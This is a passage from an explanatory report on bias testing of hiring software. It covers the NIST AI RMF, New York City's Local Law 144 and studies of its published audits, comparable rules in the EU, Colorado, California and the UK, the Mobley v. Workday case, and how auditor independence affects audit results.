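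Keeping the original model also carries legal risk. If a company tested the second model and rejected it without a good reason, that would be evidence against it in the third step of a disparate impact case, where a plaintiff can show that the company refused a less discriminatory alternative. Some lawyers might therefore advise companies not to look for alternatives, which would leave avoidable disparities in place.

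The developer should also confirm the improvement on new applicants, because the two models differ by only six selections from group B, which could be due to chance.

### Who decides and who checks

NIST suggests that organisations document who is ultimately responsible for a system's decisions and whether that person understands its purpose and weaknesses. It also suggests recording who investigates complaints and whether that person has the authority to change, limit or stop the system. For the CV screener, the organisation would need to name a particular manager, not just "the HR department". If the invented rule requires suspension, that manager has to be able to order it while there are still vacancies to fill.

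NIST recommends that AI systems be assessed regularly by internal experts who were not their front-line developers, by independent assessors, or by both. It also advises checking whether testers have enough independence, standing and resources, and whether they have an incentive to find problems. For example, a tester whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to avoid finding problems that could delay it.

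Banks often separate these roles into three "lines of defence". The first is the developers and the managers who use a model. The second is a risk department, which can challenge the model and set limits. The third is the internal auditors, who check whether the other two did their jobs. The 2026 framework for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, covers credit decisions among other uses of AI. It puts performance monitoring under one heading, and internal audit and independent challenge under another.

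A company of 20 people can't staff three departments, but it could have someone other than the developer run the test, and it could hire an outsider to review the test once a year. Separating these roles makes mistakes easier to catch, but it does not make the audit independent of the company, because the company would still pay everyone involved.

### Monitoring and appeals

A correction that works at launch may stop working as applicants, vacancies or the software change. NIST calls this change in performance "drift" and recommends regular monitoring to detect it.

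Frequent checks on small groups of applicants produce many false alarms. Suppose the long-run selection rates are 50% for group A and 45% for group B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. If 150 people from group A and 50 from group B apply each month, the monthly ratio would still fall below 0.8 by chance about one month in four. A company that suspended the screener every time would soon start ignoring the alarm. It could instead combine several months of data, or use a sequential test that allows for repeated checks.

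NIST also suggests comparing the system with simpler models and with human performance. Without that comparison, a company may replace biased software with recruiters who are more biased, or keep software that is no better than a short checklist.

Appeals can reveal mistakes that monitoring misses. NIST advises organisations to analyse how many people appeal, on what grounds and with what result, and to measure how many people know they can appeal. The screener wrongly rejected 12 qualified people from group B. If a quarter of them know about the appeal process and a third of those use it, the company will receive one appeal and might wrongly conclude that such errors are rare.

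Appeals also depend on people suspecting a mistake. An applicant who receives a standard rejection letter may not know that software was involved. For problems that are hard to measure, NIST also suggests bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding faults. It cites a bounty for algorithmic bias that Twitter ran in 2021.

### The generative AI profile

On 26 July 2024 NIST released the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, a supplement to the framework. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including harmful bias and homogenisation. Harmful bias includes stereotyped content and worse performance in some languages or for some groups. Homogenisation means that outputs become too uniform, which can spread the same errors widely.

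The profile adapts Measure 2.11 to systems that write text or make images. It recommends choosing benchmarks that suit the system's use, and recording their limitations and whether the model may have seen the questions in training. It also recommends testing with counterfactual prompts, which change a detail such as a person's sex, and with vague prompts such as "leader", to see whom the model depicts.

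If a generative model feeds into a yes-or-no decision, the profile advises applying ordinary fairness metrics to that decision where appropriate. An employer that uses a chatbot to summarise CVs would compare shortlisting rates across groups, as well as how the summaries describe people in each group. Like the main framework, the profile lets the organisation decide how much disparity is acceptable.

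### The revision

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework among its upcoming work. Its web pages still described the revision as in progress that summer. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the renamed version of its main page on AI, still linked to the framework after an update on 30 September 2026. NIST does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

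The instruction does not mention bias or fairness, so Measure 2.11 could remain with small changes. Its introduction says that fairness includes "concerns for equality and equity", and it recommends diverse staff, so those passages are obvious candidates for removal. Removing the tests would be a much larger change. NIST plans to update the Playbook only after revising the framework. Until then, an auditor who relies on either should record the version and keep a copy.

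NIST still measures differences between groups in its face recognition tests, but its March briefing does not describe any of its newer programmes as measuring bias between groups. The briefing lists evaluations of general ability, national security risks and the security of AI agents. It also lists tests of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party narratives, but these measure political slant rather than discrimination. The briefing still lists ARIA, a socio-technical testing programme that NIST launched in May 2024, as a way to study AI's positive and negative impacts.

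NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which began in July 2026, tests models on data that developers haven't seen. Its first three tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, all involve analysing images, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. Under the plan (NIST, 2026), outsiders can propose a dataset and a task. A proposed task could presumably compare errors across groups, but NIST will choose only a few proposals at first, based partly on how easy they are to add.

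### Does the framework reduce bias?

NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) leaves evaluating the framework's effects to future work and encourages organisations to assess their own progress. It lists nine benefits users can expect, including better documentation, clearer decisions about whether to deploy a system, and more capacity for testing. All nine concern how an organisation works. Better processes might reduce disparities between groups, but the list does not include this as a benefit.

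Measuring the effect of NIST's framework on disparities would require comparing companies that adopted it with similar ones that didn't, before and after adoption. Companies that volunteer may already be more careful, so a simple comparison could overstate its effect. "Adoption" could also mean anything from completing a checklist to giving a risk department the power to cancel products.

Individual cases provide evidence about some of the framework's steps, but none tests the framework as a whole. The health-care study supports looking for the cause of a disparity before adjusting the scores, and the pymetrics study supports monitoring real decisions even after a correction. Amsterdam's careful process kept the city from adopting a biased model, though it didn't produce a fair one.

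### The missing pass mark

A company can measure a large disparity, document it, accept the risk and still say that it followed the AI RMF. Two companies with the same impact ratio can set different limits, so that one suspends its software and the other keeps using it. An applicant or regulator who knows only that a company uses the framework therefore knows almost nothing about how its software treats people.

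The framework's flexibility has practical advantages. No single metric suits every system, and a universal number would have to work for both a company with 50 applicants and one with 50,000. It could also be misused, as the four-fifths rule has been. NIST developed the framework with more than 240 organisations, so agreement on one number would have been hard to reach.

NIST took the same approach in its outline for a proposed international standard on AI testing, saying the draft would avoid detailed prescriptions because AI and its testing methods are changing quickly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, supported frameworks that are "agile, risk-aware, and grounded in operational realities". The Leadership Conference's *Comments on Proposed Zero Draft Outline for a Standard on AI* (2025), from a coalition of civil rights groups, instead called for explicit civil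 rights safeguards in the standard. The coalition argued that discrimination is itself a sign that a system is unreliable.

The case for flexibility is strong when the alternative is a single numerical limit for every system, but much weaker when the alternative is limits for a particular use. Lending and hiring each have their own laws, data and typical harms, so guidance for just one of them could be far more specific. NIST's *Now Available* announced one such project, on managing bias in credit decisions, which was to produce a free practice guide.

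Even without a common limit, a regulator or customer could require a company to disclose which metric it chose, what limit it set and when, and what it did when the system exceeded that limit. The Playbook already suggests recording most of this information. Disclosure would let outsiders see whether a company had raised its limit after a bad result, or had accepted a disparity that a competitor corrected.

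## New York City's bias audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers and employment agencies from using certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has tested the software for bias within the past year. It also requires employers to publish the results, which NIST's framework does not require. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

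The law sets no pass mark. If groups A and B were racial groups, the company would have to publish the CV screener's impact ratio of 0.76, and could then keep using the screener.

### Which tools and employers the law covers

The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool". The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which sets out how to apply the law, narrows this term in two ways. The software must produce a prediction or classification, such as a score or a ranking, and a computer must have chosen at least some of the inputs and their weights. The employer must also rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including people's judgement.

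The law can cover software that only screens applicants early on, according to the department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). It does not cover software that searches a database of CVs or picks people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied. For the law to apply, the job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job associated with an office there. The law also covers employment agencies in the city.

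The employer is responsible for the audit, even if it bought the software. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) attributes this mainly to the limits of the city's powers, since few of the companies that build these tools are likely to be based in the city.

### Auditors, notices and penalties

An auditor counts as independent if they had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool, do not work for the employer or the vendor, and have no significant financial interest in either. The employer can choose and pay the auditor, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors.

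The employer must post a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website. The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people whose race or sex is unknown, and each category's number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio. The employer does not have to send the city a copy.

Employers must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. They need not notify someone who lives in New Jersey and applies for a job in Manhattan. Employers must also explain how to request an alternative, if one is available, but the rule does not require them to provide one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates the protection when it describes a right to opt out of the tool.

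Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Wright and colleagues note that the law does not specify whether violations are counted per system, per applicant or per job posting, which makes the cost of breaking it hard to predict.

### How auditors calculate the ratios

For software that selects or rejects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In each of these three comparisons, the auditor divides every category's selection rate by the highest rate in that comparison. The table shows some of the categories in the city's example of a CV screener.

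| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41% | 0.79 |

The last ratio would have risen to 0.90 if the software had selected one more of the 17 women. Because figures for small groups are unstable, an auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still justify the omission and give the category's number of applicants and selection rate.

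Other software gives each applicant a score and leaves the cutoff to the employer. In that case the auditor finds the median score for the whole sample and calculates each category's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median:

Impact ratio = category's scoring rate ÷ highest scoring rate of any category

In the city's example, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". About 54% of men and 45% of women score above the median, so the ratio for women is 0.82. Only 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. An employer with these results would comply with Local Law 144 by publishing them, but other laws against discrimination would still apply.

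The median is a poor guide when an employer interviews only the top scorers, because groups with equal scoring rates can still differ widely near the top.

The required calculations leave out age, disability, pregnancy and religion, and do not use labels. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rule leaves the auditor to decide how to gain access to the system, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

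### What researchers found on employers' websites

Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
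| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, might consider its software exempt, might be waiting for an auditor, or might have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". They drew most of their sample from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or shops.

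*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer search that was not limited to a sample. By November 2024, the researchers had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

Much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from counting ratios in one and audits in the other. In the Cornell study, only nine of the 386 impact ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. In the later study, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below it. The city's example of a CV screener contains 23 ratios. If 2.3% of all ratios were low, and they were spread at random, about 41% of audits of that size would contain at least one low ratio.

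All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results that included a low ratio, a non-White group did less than four-fifths as well as White applicants. The rest followed no clear pattern, as one would expect if chance in small groups accounted for some of them.

Published audits may also show better results than unpublished ones. According to the Cornell study, auditors told Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in late 2023, that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to post it. Employers have a motive to withhold low ratios, because publishing them could help a rejected applicant sue, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's penalties. The Cornell researchers also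 learned of an employer that had removed a report with ratios below 0.8, though possibly only because it had stopped using the software.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

Whether the law requires an audit depends on how an employer uses its software, which outsiders cannot observe. Suppose two employers use the same CV screener to help decide whom to interview. The first gives the screener's score 40% of the weight, and gives a recruiter's rating and a written test 30% each. The second gives the score 33%, the rating 34% and the test 33%. Only the first employer needs an audit, although the score could affect applicants almost as much at the second.

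An employer can therefore avoid the law by changing a formula, or by describing its recruiters as the main decision-makers. If the recruiters follow the score nearly every time, the software might still be covered, but the employer makes that judgement, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey in the Cornell study, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

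Groves and colleagues analysed 46 public comments from January 2023 and found that civil society groups often wanted the city to drop the requirement that software "substantially assist" a decision, while industry wanted to keep it. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted blamed the narrow definition on lobbying by vendors and large employers. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, bills in the state legislature would close the gap left by this definition and let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors.

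### Whose hiring an audit describes

Employers that use the same software can share one audit based on their combined data. An employer that has already used the software must contribute its own records, but the rule sets no minimum share. An employer using it for the first time can rely entirely on other employers' results.

Combining data from several employers can hide a bad result at one of them. Suppose a vendor's existing clients selected 4,950 of 9,900 applicants from group A and 4,752 of 9,900 from group B, a ratio of 0.96. A new client then adds data on 100 applicants from each group, having selected 50 from A and 30 from B. Its own ratio is 0.60, but the combined ratio is still 0.96. The employers' data can be combined even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs.

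Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all on tools from the vendor HireVue, seemed to include results from the same analyses. Sharing data is lawful, but a reader who treated these reports as separate tests would overestimate the evidence. The researchers could not identify the job involved in 62% of the audits.

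Auditors also told Groves and colleagues that vendors resisted handing over records employers needed in order to comply with the law, sometimes citing confidentiality agreements. One auditor said that a dishonest colleague could easily pick rows of data that gave "stellar results".

The auditor may use test data if there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, though the city does not define that phrase. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Such scores do not reflect how the software treats anyone, and if they are drawn the same way for every group, they will tend to produce ratios near 1 in a large sample.

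### Applicants of unknown race or sex

The law does not require applicants to disclose their race or sex, and the city forbids auditors from inferring either. In 83% of the audits, data on race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several audits, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of selection rates that a group might really have. If the software selected s of the group's n known applicants, and x other applicants are of unknown group, then:

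s ÷ (n + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Both limits assume that everyone whose group is unknown belongs to the group in question. The lower limit assumes that the software rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all.

The CV screener selected 76 of the 200 applicants known to be in group B. If another 50 applicants had not stated their group, group B's selection rate could be anywhere from 30.4% to 50.4%. With group A's rate fixed at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.61 to 1.01.

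Under this method, 70% of the impact ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. The missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, so this figure shows how uncertain the ratios are, not how many tools discriminate. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

Employers must disclose how many people are of unknown group, but not how many of those people the software selected. Publishing that second number would narrow the range considerably. If the software selected 20 of the 50 in the example, group B's ratio would lie between 0.66 and 0.87. The lower figure assumes that group B includes all 30 rejected people and none of the selected ones, and the upper figure assumes that it includes all 20 selected people and none of the rejected ones. The employer already has this number because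 it knows what happened to every application.

### Why so few complaints lead anywhere

The department has relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. It asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, any notice they received, and an explanation of the suspected violation. An applicant would normally learn about the tool from the notice, so an employer that sends no notice and posts no audit also withholds the facts needed to file a complaint. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study.

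The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. According to DLA Piper's summary, the reviewers made test calls about hiring software to 311, the city's general helpline, and 75% never reached the department. Even an applicant who had worked out that an employer was breaking the law would probably not have reached the department by calling 311.

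The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations. The department's staff had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped them assess the audits.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. A demonstration could help an inspector determine whether the law covers a tool by showing how recruiters use its score.

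The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has since gained more money, more staff, and a research and analytics division under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies from November, lists algorithmic decisions among the early priorities of the commissioner, Sam Levine, along with pricing and subscriptions. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The city is also working on a wider strategy for regulating how AI affects workers, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

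These changes give the department more capacity to find violations, but it is unclear whether it has yet penalised anyone under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in June 2025.

### A public record and a body of practice

One auditor defended the law to Groves and colleagues as a "first pancake", which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better. On this view, the city deserves credit for creating a public record of how hiring software treats people and for giving auditors a chance to learn their trade.

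The law has created a public record, most of which employers would have had little reason to publish voluntarily. Researchers have used it to compare 116 audits and show how much missing data could change the results. But they spent hundreds of hours assembling the record because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers erased earlier results by posting new audits at the same web address. Of the 25 reports found from 2023, only 13 had a successor from 2024. Auditors also varied in whether they used newer data for the second audit, so a better ratio might reflect a change in the records they chose.

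The case that the law created a body of practice is somewhat stronger. Practitioners wrote detailed audit criteria for the law in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their audit company, Eticas, built to run the required tests, and the problems they had with data and metrics. One interviewee said that audits had led clients to document their AI systems and given staff a common language for discussing them. These accounts come from people who sell audits or related services, but they describe specific work that the law prompted.

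That work has not produced a consistent standard. Some interviewees thought an auditor could advise a client on how to fix a biased tool, while others thought this would compromise the auditor's independence. Some early audits were done by another department of the same employer, which the rule does not allow. Auditors reported that colleagues still inferred race and sex from names, and one client with no data on sex assumed half its applicants were women. Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently and generally disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In 54% of the published audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate.

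There is no good evidence that the law has made hiring fairer. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but avoided using them for jobs in New York City, which shows that the law can change behaviour. This may have left its applicants better or worse off, because the law does not require an audit of the recruiters who make the decisions instead.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws make employers register an audit with the regulator before they use a tool, and that the regulator publish every audit in one place. This would preserve old results and make missing renewals easy to spot. It would not reveal employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt, unless they also had to register the tools they think the law doesn't cover and explain how they use them.

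## Other laws and the independence of auditors

New York City makes employers publish the results of their bias audits. Other authorities make testing a condition of sale, treat it as evidence after a complaint, or inspect the companies themselves. The table compares how five sets of rules apply to software that screens job applicants.

| Rules | Must anyone test for bias? | Who checks | When they apply |
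|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, the supplier | Mostly the supplier itself | From 2 December 2027 |
| Colorado's AI law | No | The attorney general, for notices and records | From 1 January 2027 |
| California's employment rules | No, but testing counts as evidence | A court or the state's civil rights agency | Since 1 October 2025 |
| California's privacy rules | Not directly, but one exemption depends on the tool not discriminating | The state's privacy agency or attorney general | From 1 January 2027 |
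| UK data protection law | Not by name, but the regulator expects it | The Information Commissioner | Already in force |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its provider, normally the company that develops it, must examine the training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will assess. The provider must also test the system against metrics and limits set in advance, and describe any potentially discriminatory effects in the technical documentation.

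The Act lets the provider choose the metric and limit. The maker of the CV screener could choose equal opportunity, allow a gap of 10 percentage points and pass, because the true positive rates are equal. It would not have to report the impact ratio of 0.76. A rejected applicant could still sue under national laws against indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact.

Before selling hiring software, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the software meets the EU AI Act's requirements. The provider carries out this check itself and signs a declaration. Only some biometric systems need an outside assessor, mainly when the provider has not fully applied official technical standards. The Act therefore requires bias testing of hiring software but not an independent bias audit.

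Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act in each country, can demand a system's documentation and datasets. A body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, can also request the documentation. If the documentation isn't enough to tell whether the system broke the law, the body can ask the surveillance authority to organise a test. Providers that neglect these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

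A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. New York employers make a similar judgement in private, but the European Union requires the provider to write down its reasoning before sale and register the system. Authorities can ask to see that reasoning. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a screener that scores applicants would probably not qualify.

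None of these duties applies to hiring software yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. According to the amendment's preamble, the reasons for the postponement were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, so some screening tools may go untested well into 2028. Providers can already process sensitive data to look for bias, under the conditions described earlier.

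### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have gone further than the EU in one respect, by making organisations that use AI, as well as the companies that build it, responsible for preventing discrimination. The act never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the state replaced it less than three weeks later. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, 2026, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*) and the required impact assessments (Goodwin, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*).

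The provisions that remain in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* are mostly rights for individuals. An employer must tell applicants that it uses automated technology in a decision about them. If it rejects someone, it must explain in plain language within 30 days what part the technology played. The applicant can correct factual errors in the data, but not the score itself, and can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained for the job, have the authority to overturn the decision, and not simply defer to the software.

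These rights could help someone whose CV the software misread, but an applicant from group B would not learn from them that the screener selects 38% of her group and 50% of group A. Suppliers must disclose a tool's "known limitations", but a supplier that has never tested for bias knows of fewer.

The law does not require suppliers to test their tools, but its liability provisions give them a financial reason to do so. Applicants can't sue under the new law, but in a case under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, a court must divide fault between the supplier and the employer. A contract cannot make one of them pay for discrimination that the other caused, unless the employer used the tool in a way its supplier never intended.

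The law also covers more tools than New York City's. It applies when a tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, so it would probably cover both employers in the earlier example, who gave the screener's score 40% and 33% of the weight.

Enforcement may be light at first. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the state's Department of Law, assuming the department would need two-fifths of a full-time post. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) notes in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. He wants a binding delay of at least 12 months after the final rules appear, because the promise doesn't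 prevent earlier enforcement.

Other states have concentrated on liability. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Since October, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls this the strictest such provision in any state. Colorado's new law has a very similar rule.

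### California's two sets of rules

California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment discrimination rules, does not require employers to test for bias, but testing can help them defend against a discrimination claim. Under its rules on automated decisions, a court can consider an employer's bias testing or lack of it, including how recent and thorough the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded. Employers must keep data from their automated tools for four years, so an applicant who sues should be able to get the records needed to calculate selection rates.

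Under this approach, a weak audit should carry little weight. If the maker of the CV screener had tested it only once, three years ago, on another employer's applicants, a court could discount the result. An employer that found the ratio of 0.76 and ignored it might be worse off than one that had never tested, which could discourage some employers from testing. The rule makes avoiding tests less tempting by letting applicants point to their absence.

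From January 2027, the state's privacy rules will require a business that uses automated technology for an important decision to let people either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes an exemption for tools that an employer uses solely to assess whether someone can do the job, provided the tools work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on the exemption would be wise to have evidence that its tools meet both conditions, including a bias test for the second.

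However, the privacy rules apply only to technology that substantially replaces human judgement. An employer avoids them if a recruiter knows how to interpret the score, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The rules also exempt most small businesses and non-profits, whereas Colorado's law covers employers of any size.

### The UK regulator's own audits

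Between August 2023 and May 2024, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office audited companies that make or supply AI recruitment tools, with the companies' agreement, and published the findings in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from details such as their names, often without the candidates' knowledge. The regulator considered these guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias. Some companies had collected far more personal data than they needed and kept it indefinitely to build databases of potential candidates.

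The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them fully or partly. An audit that measured only impact ratios could have missed the search filters, because a tool may offer a discriminatory filter that few recruiters have used. But the published report gives no selection rates by group and does not name the companies, so employers can't use it to compare products.

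### The federal retreat from disparate impact

While some states were adding rules on automated hiring, the US government was withdrawing from disparate impact law, which most bias audits serve. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and told the attorney general to begin repealing the regulations that allowed them. In July the OCC, a bank regulator, stopped examining banks for disparate impact in lending. The EEOC decided to close its pending disparate impact charges by the end of September. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The department's 2026 opinion on Title VII and the EEOC's plan to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines continue this policy.

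An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so workers can still bring disparate impact claims in court after filing a charge with the EEOC and receiving a right-to-sue notice. The Supreme Court recognised such claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act in 2005 and under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. The order does not affect state laws.

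Title VI is the exception because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue to enforce its disparate impact regulations. Only the government could enforce the Justice Department's rules, so private lawsuits cannot make up for their repeal.

Losing the EEOC's help hurts applicants even where they can still sue, because the agency can demand an employer's hiring records during an investigation. An applicant usually has to file a lawsuit and defeat a motion to dismiss before getting any records, and until then may know only that she was rejected. Published audits and the four years of records that California requires are therefore more useful to applicants than they were when the EEOC actively pursued these cases.

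### The demand for neutral models

Federal policy now applies a different idea of bias to the language models the government buys. An executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In guidance issued that December, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts. Suppliers can meet much of the requirement by disclosing how they instruct and evaluate their models.

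The order concerns the content a model generates, whereas a bias audit of hiring software examines how the software treats people. A model could pass every test of political slant and still give lower scores to CVs with Black names. The order lists the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in a model's output among the distortions it objects to. A developer that runs the kind of test NIST recommends and finds that its model depicts nearly every "leader" as a man may therefore hesitate to correct this in a product it hopes to sell to the government. The order does not forbid the test or cover software that private employers buy.

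### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched US case on hiring software is against a supplier, Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used its software and was rejected each time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

Workday argued that discrimination law covers employers and not their software suppliers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated part of the hiring decision to its software. She distinguished this from selling a spreadsheet that employers use to sort applicants by their own criteria. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination.

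In May 2025 the judge provisionally let the age claims proceed as a collective action, which other applicants could choose to join. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the court again refused to dismiss claims against Workday in June 2026. The plaintiffs now also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability.

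Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's response of 10 November. Workday asked the court to reject the new classes, which it said could include millions of people, and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It also argued that the three features at issue came from two different companies, were trained on different data and work differently for each customer. According to Mills, the hearing on the collective is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

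If the collective breaks up, each member would have to sue alone, and few are likely to think one lost job application justifies the cost. If the agency theory survives to a final judgment, suppliers could be liable for disparities in their customers' decisions. California has already moved in this direction by defining an employer's "agent" to include companies that screen applicants for the employer.

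Workday's argument about its customers' settings also applies to suppliers' own audits. If the software behaves differently for each of more than 11,500 organisations, a single ratio for all of them could hide disparities, as pymetrics' pooled figures did. A supplier worried about liability would do better to test each feature at each large customer and offer smaller customers a way to run the test themselves.

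### Who pays the auditor

All these uses of testing depend on people being able to trust the results. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed 152 people involved in algorithmic auditing and interviewed ten industry leaders. They warned that, without common standards, outsiders could not easily verify a company's claim that its product had passed an audit. They recommended requiring independent audits against clear standards, publishing the main findings, and accrediting auditors in some form.

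In most bias audits, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports a serious disparity may lose the client, and other companies may hear that a competing auditor is more lenient. The best evidence that this arrangement affects audits comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo and three co-authors ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own environmental auditors. For a random half of the factories, auditors were instead assigned at random and paid from a common fund, and some of their readings were checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

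The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. It does show that auditors who depend on their clients can produce badly misleading results and that changing the arrangement can help, though no comparable experiment exists for AI.

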